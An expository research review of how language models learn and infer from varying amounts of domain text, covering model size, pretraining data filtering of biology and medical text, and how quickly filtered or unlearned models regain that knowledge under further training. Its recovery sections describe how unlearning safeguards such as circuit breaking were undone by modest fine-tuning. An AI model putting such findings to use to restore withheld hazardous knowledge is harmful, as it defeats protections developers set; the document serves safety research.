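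If a dose-response experiment uses invented facts, and each question requires combining two that never appear together in the training text, recall could rise to 100% while the model's immediate answers stay at chance accuracy. The experimenter might conclude that domain text doesn't support the inference, even though the same model would succeed if it could write out its reasoning first. The brass-token questions in the example design avoid this problem because each needs only one learned fact.

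### Which limits remain

Recent models are better at combining real facts without writing out intermediate steps. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

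These figures fall faster than the formula predicts if s is constant. An accuracy of 60% on two facts corresponds to about 77% per fact, which would give 46% on three. The same calculation gives 17% for Opus 4. Unless the three-fact questions used more obscure facts, s gets smaller as the number of facts grows.

The failure to combine two invented facts may well persist in large models from 2026. None of this work repeats that experiment on such a model, but Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar failure in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They invented two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The training text stated every fact about both worlds but combined facts only for the first. On two-fact questions about the second world, a standard transformer never scored above 1.2%.

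Zhang and Chen then designed a network that processes each sentence twice and passes the name in the middle to the second round in the same form as names read from the text. When they scored only the final answers during training, two of the network's three versions answered nearly all the questions about the second world. This supports Balesni and colleagues' explanation.

The success didn't last under ordinary training, where a model has to predict every token. In four of six runs with the most successful version, accuracy rose to between 89% and 98% and then fell. In the other two, it peaked at about 50%. The six runs ended with accuracies between 14% and 86%. The model could still recall both facts during the decline, so even perfect recall doesn't guarantee that inference will last. The runs made 3,000 passes over a small dataset, far more repetition than in normal pretraining, so the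 decline may not occur in large models.

A model can also fail at inference when the prompt contains every fact it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three link each of these people to someone born in the same year, and the last asks for the birth year of one of the linked people. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, scored only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Because the prompt supplies the facts, q is effectively 1, so the low score comes from s and more domain text would not have helped these models.

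Models can join facts much more easily when they reason in writing. Assistants can now usually do this before they answer, which brings s closer to 1 and makes recall the main limit. Researchers who study unwanted inferences should therefore test each copy with and without written reasoning. If they plot only immediate answers, they could conclude that a model can't make an inference that its users will easily get from it.

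### Practice at combining facts

Inference scores can also jump while the facts in the training text stay the same. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, with 20 kinds of relation such as "instructor" and "teacher". Every training set contained all the facts, and the dose was the number of distinct practice questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used new questions of the same kind, and the models had to answer immediately.

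With 20,000 practice questions, the models reached 99.9% on questions that joined two facts. Longer chains needed many more.

| Practice questions | Accuracy, three facts | Accuracy, four facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 million | – | 6.3% |
| 2 million | – | 100% |

Fewer than a million different three-fact questions exist in this dataset. For each chain length, the models trained for the same number of steps at every dose, so longer training can't explain the jumps. Better knowledge of the facts probably doesn't explain them either, because the text stated every fact at every dose. Presumably the models had learned a general way of chaining facts, which raised s from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

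Yao and colleagues concluded that models need more questions to learn longer chains because the relations can be combined in more ways. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to chain two of them, 8,000 ways to chain three and 160,000 ways to chain four. When the team cut the four-fact combinations back to 400 by allowing only one relation in each of the first two positions, the original 20,000 questions were enough. Starting with short chains and moving on to longer ones also greatly reduced the number of questions needed.

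Domain text normally contains few questions like these, so a large dose of it might raise recall without giving the model the practice it needs. The practice doesn't always have to involve the same facts, though. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tested a different skill, inferring from examples in the prompt which attribute of a new subject to supply. The study fine-tuned a model on this task with some of the subjects it knew and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the others rose steadily with the number of subjects used in fine-tuning. Like the medical question-and-answer text that helped on the QuALITY articles, this practice seems to improve the use of facts it doesn't include.

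Adding text can also improve inference when it contains no facts the inference needs. Shaki and colleagues first trained their models on only the statements needed to work out the answers, and average accuracy was 45%, which was inconclusive. When they added further statements, for example that a later symbol in the series is not smaller than an earlier one, accuracy rose to 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. Some of this gain may have come from a better balance of "yes" and "no" answers in the training data, since the minimal set for some tests contained only one kind.

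### Facts that no document states

A model may also be able to infer a fact that a developer has removed from the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but this was not in any of the documents, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. The team did the same for four other cities. When asked to name the hidden city without writing out its reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time on average.

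The result doesn't fit the formula, because the model needs no particular document. Any three accurate distances are normally enough to locate a point on the globe, so removing some documents would have little effect as long as enough remained. The team trained the model on about 5,000 statements per city but did not establish how many it needed.

Another of their tasks gives a rough lower limit on the dose. Models trained on individual flips of a coin had to tell whether it landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. The team calculated that even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to be 90% confident. The probabilities that the models assigned to an 80% bias differed in the expected direction between the two coins. The team could use these probabilities to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by the coin they were trained on.

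GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models, though the two may differ in more than size. Performance was unreliable overall, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models at the time were unlikely to make dangerous inferences in this way.

Later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the hidden-city result with evidence that models can infer the behaviour their training examples share. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on insecure code that then output the sentence "The code I write is insecure." No published follow-up appears to have measured how accuracy changes with the number of hints about a hidden fact, so it is unclear how much related text a developer would have to filter out to keep a model from inferring the fact.

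## How does the size of the base model change the curve?

Most of the curves measured so far come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who tests a filter on a small model needs to know whether a larger one would follow the same curve.

### Start, slope and ceiling

On the log-linear stretch of a curve, a model with N parameters has

accuracy = a(N) + b(N) · log₁₀(x), up to a ceiling c(N)

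where x is the dose in millions of tokens. The start, a(N), is the accuracy at 1 million tokens, where the logarithm is zero. The slope, b(N), is the number of points that each tenfold increase in the dose adds. A larger model may have a higher start because it already knows more, a steeper slope because it gains more from the same text, or a higher ceiling. (A model below the critical size in the biography experiments has no log-linear stretch at all, so the formula doesn't apply to it.)

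In this invented example, each of the last three models differs from the first in only one term.

| Model | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 100M tokens | Dose needed for 60% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 48% | 56% | 316M | 70% |
| Higher start | 48% | 56% | 64% | 32M | 70% |
| Steeper slope | 40% | 52% | 64% | 46M | 70% |
| Higher ceiling | 40% | 48% | 56% | 316M | 80% |

At 100 million tokens, the model with the higher start and the one with the steeper slope both score 64%, so comparing sizes at a single dose can't distinguish a higher start from a steeper slope. Comparing them at a very small dose isolates the start. To compare slopes, the experimenter subtracts each model's accuracy at one dose from its accuracy at a larger one, which removes the start, and compares the differences. The ceiling takes the most compute to measure, because the experimenter has to raise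 the dose until every model's accuracy levels off.

A larger model can have a steeper slope without learning more facts per token, because it may be better at using the facts it has learned. In the first section's formula, p × q, suppose that p, the chance of knowing a fact, is 40%, 50% and 60% at three doses for both a small and a large model. If q, the chance of using a known fact, is 0.5 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, the small model scores 20%, 25% and 30%, and the large one scores 32%, 40% and 48%. The large model's curve starts higher and is steeper, even though p is the same for both. This could easily happen in practice, since the small models that Berglund and colleagues trained could describe the invented chatbots as well as the large ones but were worse at behaving like them.

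Open-book accuracy gives a rough estimate of q because the prompt supplies the fact. Dividing closed-book accuracy by open-book accuracy would give 40%, 50% and 60% for both models in the example. On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter would first have to correct for guessing. If the large model's curve is still steeper after this division, the large model probably learns more than the small one from the same text.

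### Four sizes of Qwen3

Han and colleagues came closest to a full experiment on dose and size. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on their best mixture of synthetic documents and questions about the QuALITY texts. Accuracy rose log-linearly at all four sizes up to 88 million tokens. The team used the fitted lines to estimate how much synthetic text each model would need to match the score it had reached with a search system before this training.

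They give the answers as multiples of the original text, which is about 1.75 million tokens long. The last two columns below convert the multiples into tokens and compare them with the largest dose in the experiment.

| Model | Multiple of the original text | Synthetic tokens | Relative to the largest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 813× | 1.4 billion | 16× |
| 4B | 177× | 310 million | 3.5× |
| 8B | 142× | 249 million | 2.8× |
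| 14B | 102× | 179 million | 2.0× |

The largest dose was only about 50 times the original text, so all four estimates are extrapolations. The extrapolation for the 14-billion-parameter model is modest, but the one for the smallest model depends on its line staying straight over a further sixteenfold increase. If the slope were 20% lower beyond 88 million tokens, the estimate for the smallest model would double, while the estimate for the largest would rise by only about a fifth. The estimate at 8 billion parameters has some support, because Qwen3 8B did eventually pass its target, by 70.1% to 69.2%.

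Most of the difference between sizes comes from the smallest model, which also has the least reliable estimate. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters cuts the required text by a factor of 4.6, while going from 4 to 14 billion cuts it by a factor of only 1.7.

The targets also differ, because each model has to match the score it gets when it uses the search system. Larger models are usually better at answering questions about a passage, so their targets are probably higher. If so, the multiples understate their advantage at any fixed accuracy. However, the search system also uses two models with 8 billion parameters each, one to find passages and one to rank them, so the smallest model has to match a system that includes models almost five times its size.

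It isn't possible to tell from the multiples whether the start or the slope is responsible. If T is the target, the formula gives a required dose of

x = 10^((T − a) / b)

so the exponent is the distance from start to target divided by the slope. It is about 3.15 for the smallest model and 2.25 for the largest, a ratio of 1.4. An eightfold difference in tokens therefore needs only a 40% wider gap between start and target, or a slope about 29% lower, or a smaller change in each. With an invented slope of 8 points per tenfold increase for both models, the smallest would start 25 points below its target and the largest 18.

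Han and colleagues conclude that larger models use synthetic text more efficiently, which they find intuitive because larger models can store more knowledge. But the QuALITY texts need very little storage. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so encoding each token takes at most about 17 bits, and all the texts together take no more than 30 million bits. Even at one bit per parameter, the smallest model could hold more than 50 times as much. Pretraining has probably used up a lot of that capacity, so storage may still matter, but a larger model may also learn more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues found.

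A larger model may also score higher with the same stored facts because it reasons better, and the test prompt leaves room for reasoning by asking for a short explanation before the answer. The learning rates could also play a part, because the team tried the same two at every size and they may have suited some sizes better than others. Open-book scores and a wider range of learning rates would help to separate these explanations.

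### Brazilian law exams

A second experiment used much larger doses of real text. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages. They used a classifier to select 8.4 billion tokens of legal text and trained each specialised model on seven passes over it, almost 59 billion tokens in total. For comparison, they trained general models on a single pass over about the same number of tokens of unfiltered web text.

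The test had 478 multiple-choice questions from Brazil's 2023 and 2024 bar exams. The team scored each model by the perplexity of the correct letter, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gives that letter, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct letter a 50% probability scores 2, and one that spreads its probability evenly over four letters scores 4.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that the specialised models beat the general ones at every size. They had expected specialisation to help larger models less, because a large model should have room for both legal and general knowledge. But as the models grew, the gap showed no clear trend in law and seemed to widen in medicine and accounting. The evidence for medicine and accounting is weaker because the web pages contained little relevant text and the team had to accept pages that the classifier had rated much lower.

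The specialised models also did worse than the general ones on Portuguese exams in other subjects. If the filter had simply selected better-written pages, the specialised models should have done better on those exams too.

The main result about size is that the 14-billion-parameter legal model reached its lowest perplexity after only 12.6 billion tokens, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 33.6 billion. The team describes this as sample efficiency growing with model size. The ratio of the general model's perplexity to the specialised model's also rises, from 1.6 at the smallest size to 4.3 at the largest.

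But the largest specialised model may have reached its lowest point sooner because it started to overfit earlier, not because it learned faster. It reached its best score after one and a half passes over the legal text, while the smallest took four. This would be consistent with Chai and Xiong's finding that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed pool of text. The general models repeated almost no text, and multiplying out the ratios puts their best checkpoints at about 54 billion tokens at both the smallest and the largest size. That is close to the end of the run, so they may still have been improving. The rising ratio therefore comes almost entirely from the specialised models, the only ones that went over their text repeatedly.

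Comparing the four models at the same dose within the first pass would show more directly whether the larger ones learned more per token. Training them on fresh legal text instead of repeats would also help. The experiment is good evidence that domain text still helps a 14-billion-parameter model, but weaker evidence that such a model needs less of it. The larger model also needed about 3.5 times as much compute as the smallest to reach its best score, because it uses about nine times as much compute per token.

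### Scaling laws with a term for size

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, proposed one for continued pretraining on a mixture of domain and general text:

L = E + A / N^α + B · r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ

L is the loss on domain text that the model hasn't trained on, N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens and r is the mixing ratio, so the dose is r × D domain tokens. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. E is the loss that remains however large the model or the dose. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third is the loss that longer training on the same mixture can still remove. The last term falls as r rises, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when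 r is zero.

The team fitted the formula to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 0.1 and 26 billion tokens at nine mixing ratios from 0 to 100%. The domains were code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The formula accounted for about 98% of the variation in domain loss on average. When they fitted it to two of the model sizes and predicted the third, it accounted for about 95%.

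In this formula, a larger model size shifts the whole loss curve down by a fixed amount, including its start and the level at which it would eventually flatten out. Model size (N) and the number of tokens (D) appear in separate terms, so going from 1 to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by exactly the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

Que and colleagues built this separation between size and dose into their formula, so it isn't by itself evidence against a steeper slope for larger models. All five formulas they compared kept size in a term of its own. They could have fitted the same runs with an alternative such as B / (N^δ · D^β), which lets the effect of the dose depend on size. The close fit suggests that any such effect is small compared with everything else that varied between the runs, but it doesn't rule the effect out, because a change in the mixing ratio can move the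 loss far more than a modest difference in slope would.

The team also tested the law on model sizes outside the range used to fit it. For a fixed amount of compute and a mixture that was half legal text, the law predicted that a model with about 15.5 billion parameters would do best. The team trained four models, each with that amount of compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on legal text |
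|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.6 billion | 1.49 |
| 1.8 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.42 |
| 4 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.36 |
| 14 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.31 |

The largest model outperformed the smallest after training on about one twenty-eighth as much text. Its better starting point could explain this by itself, since a 14-billion-parameter model may predict legal text better before any further training than the smallest model does after 16.6 billion tokens.

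The law is of limited use for predicting the effect of withholding text. It predicts loss, not accuracy, and in Guo and colleagues' medical runs one improved while the other got worse. It also fails at very low mixing ratios. When general text made up 5% or less of the mixture, the loss on general text rose instead of falling with more training, and the team places the turning point below 10% in all six domains. Filtering leaves a domain with a very small share of the training text, so a developer predicting its effect would need the law in the range where it is least reliable. The data points are also checkpoints instead of separate runs, so they may understate the effect of small doses.

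Later scaling laws haven't settled how model size and dose interact. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024), which predicts the best mixture for continued pretraining, uses a standard formula that also has separate terms for model size and training tokens. The more recent *M³ Scaling Law* covers repeated text, several languages and multiple stages of training. On two-stage runs, it did about as well as laws designed for continued pretraining, including the one by Que and colleagues.

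### When the model meets the text

These experiments all added the domain text after general pretraining. The same text can help more if it is also included during pretraining. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 200 billion tokens, with a 300-million-token collection of mathematical proofs mixed in throughout as a few percent of the total, and then trained on the proofs alone. It ended with a lower loss on new proofs than a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on the collection only in the second stage.

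The effect was smaller in the other two domains tested. Early exposure closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes for written music and 23% for chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. Extra passes don't seem to explain the advantage, because the second stage gave the model without early exposure as many passes as it took for the loss on unseen domain text to stop falling. Overfitting is a more likely explanation. A model trained only on a small domain corpus soon starts to memorise it, and mixing general text in between the repeats slows this down.

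Early exposure can also be less useful if the corpus is very small. With only 3 million tokens of music, even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run meant repeating the text about 67 times, and the benefit shrank or disappeared.

For written music, the advantage of early exposure grew as model size increased from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. If this holds for other kinds of text, a dose-response experiment that adds text after pretraining will underestimate the effect the same text would have had during pretraining, and the error will grow with model size. The threshold problem from the biography experiments can cause the opposite error by making a subject look too easy to learn. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody has measured both in the same model. Until someone does, a slope from continued pretraining is a poor guide to how much a large model would lose if its developer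 had left the text out of pretraining.

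## What happens when a withheld domain is fed back?

Researchers can find out what a model loses without certain text by leaving that text out of pretraining and adding it later in measured doses. Few teams have done this, because it takes at least two full pretraining runs before the first dose. But developers know that the filtered model starts with little exposure to the domain, whereas an ordinary base model may already have trained on it many times.

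Researchers can compare the filtered model with an unfiltered twin of the same size, architecture and amount of training, which shows how well the filtered model would have performed with the missing text. They can then measure tokens to parity, the dose of domain text that the filtered model needs to match its twin. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) defines recovery the same way but reports an interval, because it scores the models only every few hundred training steps.

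Even a low starting dose is above zero, because filters miss some domain text. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter caught about 98% of the relevant documents in their own test sets, and the rest would have stayed in the training data. Scattered mentions are harder to remove. The classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents in a corpus of educational web pages.

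### Biology in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models described earlier on 305 million tokens of research papers about the withheld biology, in two passes. Before this training, the strictly filtered model scored about 8 points below its unfiltered twin on the shortcut-resistant multiple-choice questions and 12 points below it on the cloze test.

They report that the filtered models resisted this training for its full length in both test formats. Unfiltered models with circuit breaking lost their protection after less than a tenth as much training. The team doesn't calculate tokens to parity, but its description implies that the filtered models still hadn't caught up at the end. If so, parity takes more than 305 million tokens.

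The cloze curve is the better guide to what the models learned. In a separate test, the team adjusted the models' internal activity, without changing their parameters, to make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. This was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but didn't work on the cloze test. The 32 questions can hardly have taught the models much biology, and the team suspects that the adjustment instead made them better at general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

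The experiment measured only the low end of the dose-response curve, because the dose was much smaller than the amount of text the filters removed. The dose was about 0.06% of the 550 billion pretraining tokens. The strict filter had removed over 8% of all documents, or about 47 billion tokens if they were of average length, though much of that was harmless text that happened to contain listed terms. Even the team's narrowest filter removed about 1% of the main pretraining documents and 2% of those in the final phase, or nearly 6 billion tokens, almost 20 times the dose.

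The text included papers from which the benchmark's developers had written the questions, so it presumably contained many of the answers. The models still learned little, perhaps partly because two passes over a research paper teach a model few facts. Yang and colleagues had found that training on their original articles alone didn't raise accuracy. The slow rise therefore reflects the form of the text as well as the amount of knowledge the filter had removed.

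### With the passage in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

The filter had lowered p (knowing a fact) in the first section's formula, p × q, and left q (using it) largely intact. Scores on general tests are consistent with this. On MMLU, the four filtered models scored between 43.2% and 44.8%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

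Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract in the prompt, which points to a low q instead. (No safeguard withstood a combination of further training on biology and open-book questions.)

The team asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine several supplied facts or notice an indirect clue. For an inference that needs only one fact, such as placing the commuter in Melbourne, the result suggests that a model trained without text about hook turns would fail until the prompt explained what a hook turn is. Nobody has tested this with personal inferences.

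### Medical text at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve closely related subjects such as biology. They compared three filters. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking keeps the documents but doesn't train the model to predict their medical tokens. Token removal replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

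After pretraining, the largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models could still produce fluent text about medicine despite lacking medical knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as possible contributing factors.

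The pair then trained each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of the unfiltered twin. They did the same with models that had learned medicine normally and then undergone RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a model's internal representations of medical text towards a random pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU models to match the twin's loss, those trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The pair used the learning rate that brought each model to this point fastest, which makes the comparison fairer, since a badly chosen rate could make any method look durable.

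These figures imply that undoing token removal took almost nine times as much text as undoing document filtering. Document filtering leaves medical phrases in otherwise ordinary pages, so a model trained with it starts from a higher dose. A model trained with token removal may also have to learn medical words that hardly ever appeared in its training text.

### Fewer tokens or a smaller share?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text, measured as a share of their pretraining compute, to reach parity. The larger models didn't necessarily need fewer tokens. The largest model was about 30 times the size of the smallest, and such models are usually trained on an amount of text proportional to their size. If every model had needed the same number of medical tokens, the share would still have fallen about thirtyfold.

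Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar experiment and published the token counts. They removed medical documents from the same kind of web text, pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and measured how many PubMed tokens each filtered model needed to match the PubMed loss of its unfiltered counterpart. The shares below are calculated from those counts. The last two columns show filtered models that also underwent suppression, either with RMU after pretraining or with another method during pretraining.

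| Parameters | Filtering alone | Share of pretraining tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 0.006% | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 0.003% | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 0.001% | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

With filtering alone, the share fell about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of tokens fell by only about a quarter. Larger models also had a harder target, because their unfiltered counterparts predicted medical text better than smaller unfiltered models did.

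All these counts are surprisingly low. A hundred thousand tokens is about as long as twenty research papers, far too little to teach a model medicine. The counts are probably low because the response was loss on medical text, not accuracy on medical questions. The unfiltered twin had trained on web pages, so part of its loss on PubMed came from the unfamiliar style of journal articles. The filtered model trained on that style during the experiment, which could make up for much of the medicine it lacked. A stricter target would be the twin's loss after the same amount of training on PubMed.

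This also helps explain how parity could take 100,000 tokens in one study and more than 305 million in another. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers, and their models, domain and filter also differed.

### Hidden or absent knowledge

Researchers also use the speed of recovery to judge whether a model already had any knowledge of the domain. If a small dose restores performance almost immediately, the knowledge was probably hidden: the parameters still stored it, but something prevented its use. If performance rises gradually, the knowledge was probably absent and the model is learning it from the text. In the formula p × q, a hidden domain has a high p and a suppressed q, and a little training can raise q for every fact at once. An absent domain has a low p, which training has to raise fact by fact.

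At first, the medical curves seem to fit this account. Loss on medical text fell steeply within a couple of training steps for the model unlearned with RMU, but gradually for the model trained on filtered data.

The clearest case of hidden knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues' models with circuit breaking, which recovered their ability to answer biology questions after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The articles can't have taught the models the answers, so the answers must already have been in the parameters.

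A fast recovery on the domain text itself is harder to interpret, because the steep part of the curve may have little to do with the domain. After RMU, the 1.8-billion-parameter model had a loss of 10.73 on medical papers, about three times the loss of the model with token removal. Guessing uniformly at random among the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.5. A model that lacked only medical knowledge would have a far lower loss, since medical papers are full of ordinary words such as "the" and "patients". Much of the sudden improvement was probably the model recovering its ability to predict ordinary English in medical papers.

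Glarou and Jaggi's experiment supports this reading. They applied RMU to models pretrained without the medical documents, and loss still fell steeply at the start of continued pretraining, so a steep fall doesn't require much hidden medical knowledge.

The total number of tokens needed for recovery may be more informative than how steeply performance rises in the first few steps. RMU on a filtered model took about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, RMU on a model that had learned medicine took only two-thirds as many tokens to undo as document filtering. The knowledge still hidden in that model could account for the difference, but the two experiments used different model sizes and training methods, so this is only a rough comparison.

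A slow recovery can also mislead. For the last column of the table, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made some of the removed medical documents harder for the model to predict. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed about 20 times as many tokens to reach parity as the model trained with filtering alone. Neither model had learned to predict those documents, so the twentyfold difference doesn't measure how much medicine each knew. The suppression steps had apparently left the parameters in a state from which medicine was harder to learn.

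### Quick relearning without hidden knowledge

Filtering also seems to block some abilities much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters that another team had pretrained with and without toxic and harmful text. Further training on harmful answers worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies, such as rudeness, that need no particular facts.

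Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found something similar for skills. They trained models on written records of chess games but never trained them to predict the reply when a player was in check. The replies stayed in the text that the models read. When the pair began training on them as well, the models learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed. (The figure was 3 to 7.5% when they counted some preparatory training that contained none of the withheld examples.)

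No one had taught the models to answer checks and then suppressed the skill, but ordinary chess had taught them most of what they needed. Before replies to check were added back to the training data, a model with 64 million parameters put only about half of its probability on legal moves, because it often ignored the check. Yet when several legal replies were available, it rated the move actually played highest among them in 64% of cases, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The first returned examples mainly taught it to stop ignoring the check and left its ranking of the legal replies unchanged.

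Reading the replies in context might have helped the models, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models still ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of cases, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

To test whether the models would have learned any new rule this quickly, the researchers scrambled the answers by replacing each correct reply with another move according to a fixed scheme. A new model learned the scrambled rule about as fast as the real one, but the models that had already learned ordinary chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule. Their advantage was therefore largely specific to real chess.

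This leaves a third possibility besides hidden and absent knowledge, which is that the model has never learned the skill but has already learned most of its parts. The pair found similarly quick relearning of country capitals and the programming language Rust in models with 7 billion parameters. A model can apply much of what it has learned from other programming languages to Rust.

### A bigger gap that is easier to close

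Marosi and Antal also propose a formula for how much of a skill comes from its own examples and how much from everything else. If a model trains on a share f of the skill's examples, then

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and all three models predict the rest of the text equally well. Suppose that a model with all the examples is right 95% of the time, so its odds are 19, and one with none is right 50% of the time, so its odds are 1. A model that keeps a tenth of the examples has odds of 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8, which is about 74%. A filter that misses a tenth of the relevant text would therefore undo more than half of its own effect.

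Without fitted constants, the formula predicted the results well for replies to check and fairly well for capitals at 7 billion parameters. It did worse on several other skills until the pair fitted constants to each, so it isn't a general law.

In chess, the odds of the model with no examples fell from about 13% to about 1.4% of the fully trained model's as both got better at predicting the rest of the game. This progress helped both models, but it helped the one with the examples more, so withholding them made a bigger difference. The same progress also reduced the number of tokens needed to learn the skill later. Once a fully trained model could reach the target accuracy, each further increase in its odds by a factor of 2.7 cut that number about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold in written formulas for molecules.

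This would explain why Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models, even though those models needed a smaller share of pretraining to recover. A developer who measured only the effect of filtering, and not recovery, could conclude that filtering becomes safer with scale.

A filtered model's score before it sees the withheld text is a poor guide to how much of that text it will need. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the level of a model without the examples. The model with the better starting score learned faster in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Predictions based on how well a normally trained model performed at the same stage were correct for 85% of pairs.

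How quickly an unwanted inference would return therefore depends on how well the rest of the training text prepares a model for it. Nothing in general text would help a model predict that drivers in Tarnholt pay with brass tokens, so this custom is more like the scrambled chess rule. Hook turns may be more like the real chess rule, because they keep turning cars off the tram tracks in the middle of the road, and a model trained on text about Melbourne's trams would already have learned part of the connection. An experimenter could check by training one filtered model on real text about traffic rules and another on the same text with the cities swapped. If the first model learned its rules much faster than the second, its earlier training must have helped, although the experiment couldn't show whether the help came from related knowledge or from mentions of hook turns that the filter had missed.

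## Can the shape of the curve separate knowledge from general capability?

The simplest reading of a dose-response curve assumes that domain text adds only domain knowledge, so the model's general ability is the same at every dose. On that assumption, if accuracy on inference questions rises with the dose, the model lacked knowledge, and if accuracy stays flat, the model lacked ability, because it has read the relevant facts and still can't make the inference.

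If the shape of the curve could separate knowledge from general capability, a developer could withhold domain text when the curve rose and leave it in when the curve was flat. But domain text may teach skills as well as facts, further training may damage skills the model already had, and a model that has read a fact hasn't necessarily learned it.

### Two models with the same curve

In the first section's formula, accuracy is p × q, where p is the chance that the model knows a fact and q is the chance that it uses a fact it knows. An accuracy curve gives only the product at each dose, which isn't enough to determine both p and q. In this invented example, two very different models produce the same curve.

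| Dose (tokens) | Model A: p | Model A: q | Model B: p | Model B: q | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 80% | 60% | 27% | 16% |
| 100 million | 30% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Model A learns new facts from the text with no change in how well it uses facts, while model B only gets better at using the facts it already had. Withholding the text would leave model A without facts it needs. Model B would still have its facts, which it learned from other text, and it might learn to use them better from many other kinds of text.

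A flat line is just as ambiguous. If p rises from 40% to 60% while q falls from 60% to 40%, accuracy is 24% at both doses, even though the model has learned 1.5 times as many facts at the higher dose. The simple reading therefore depends on q staying constant.

### What domain text teaches besides facts

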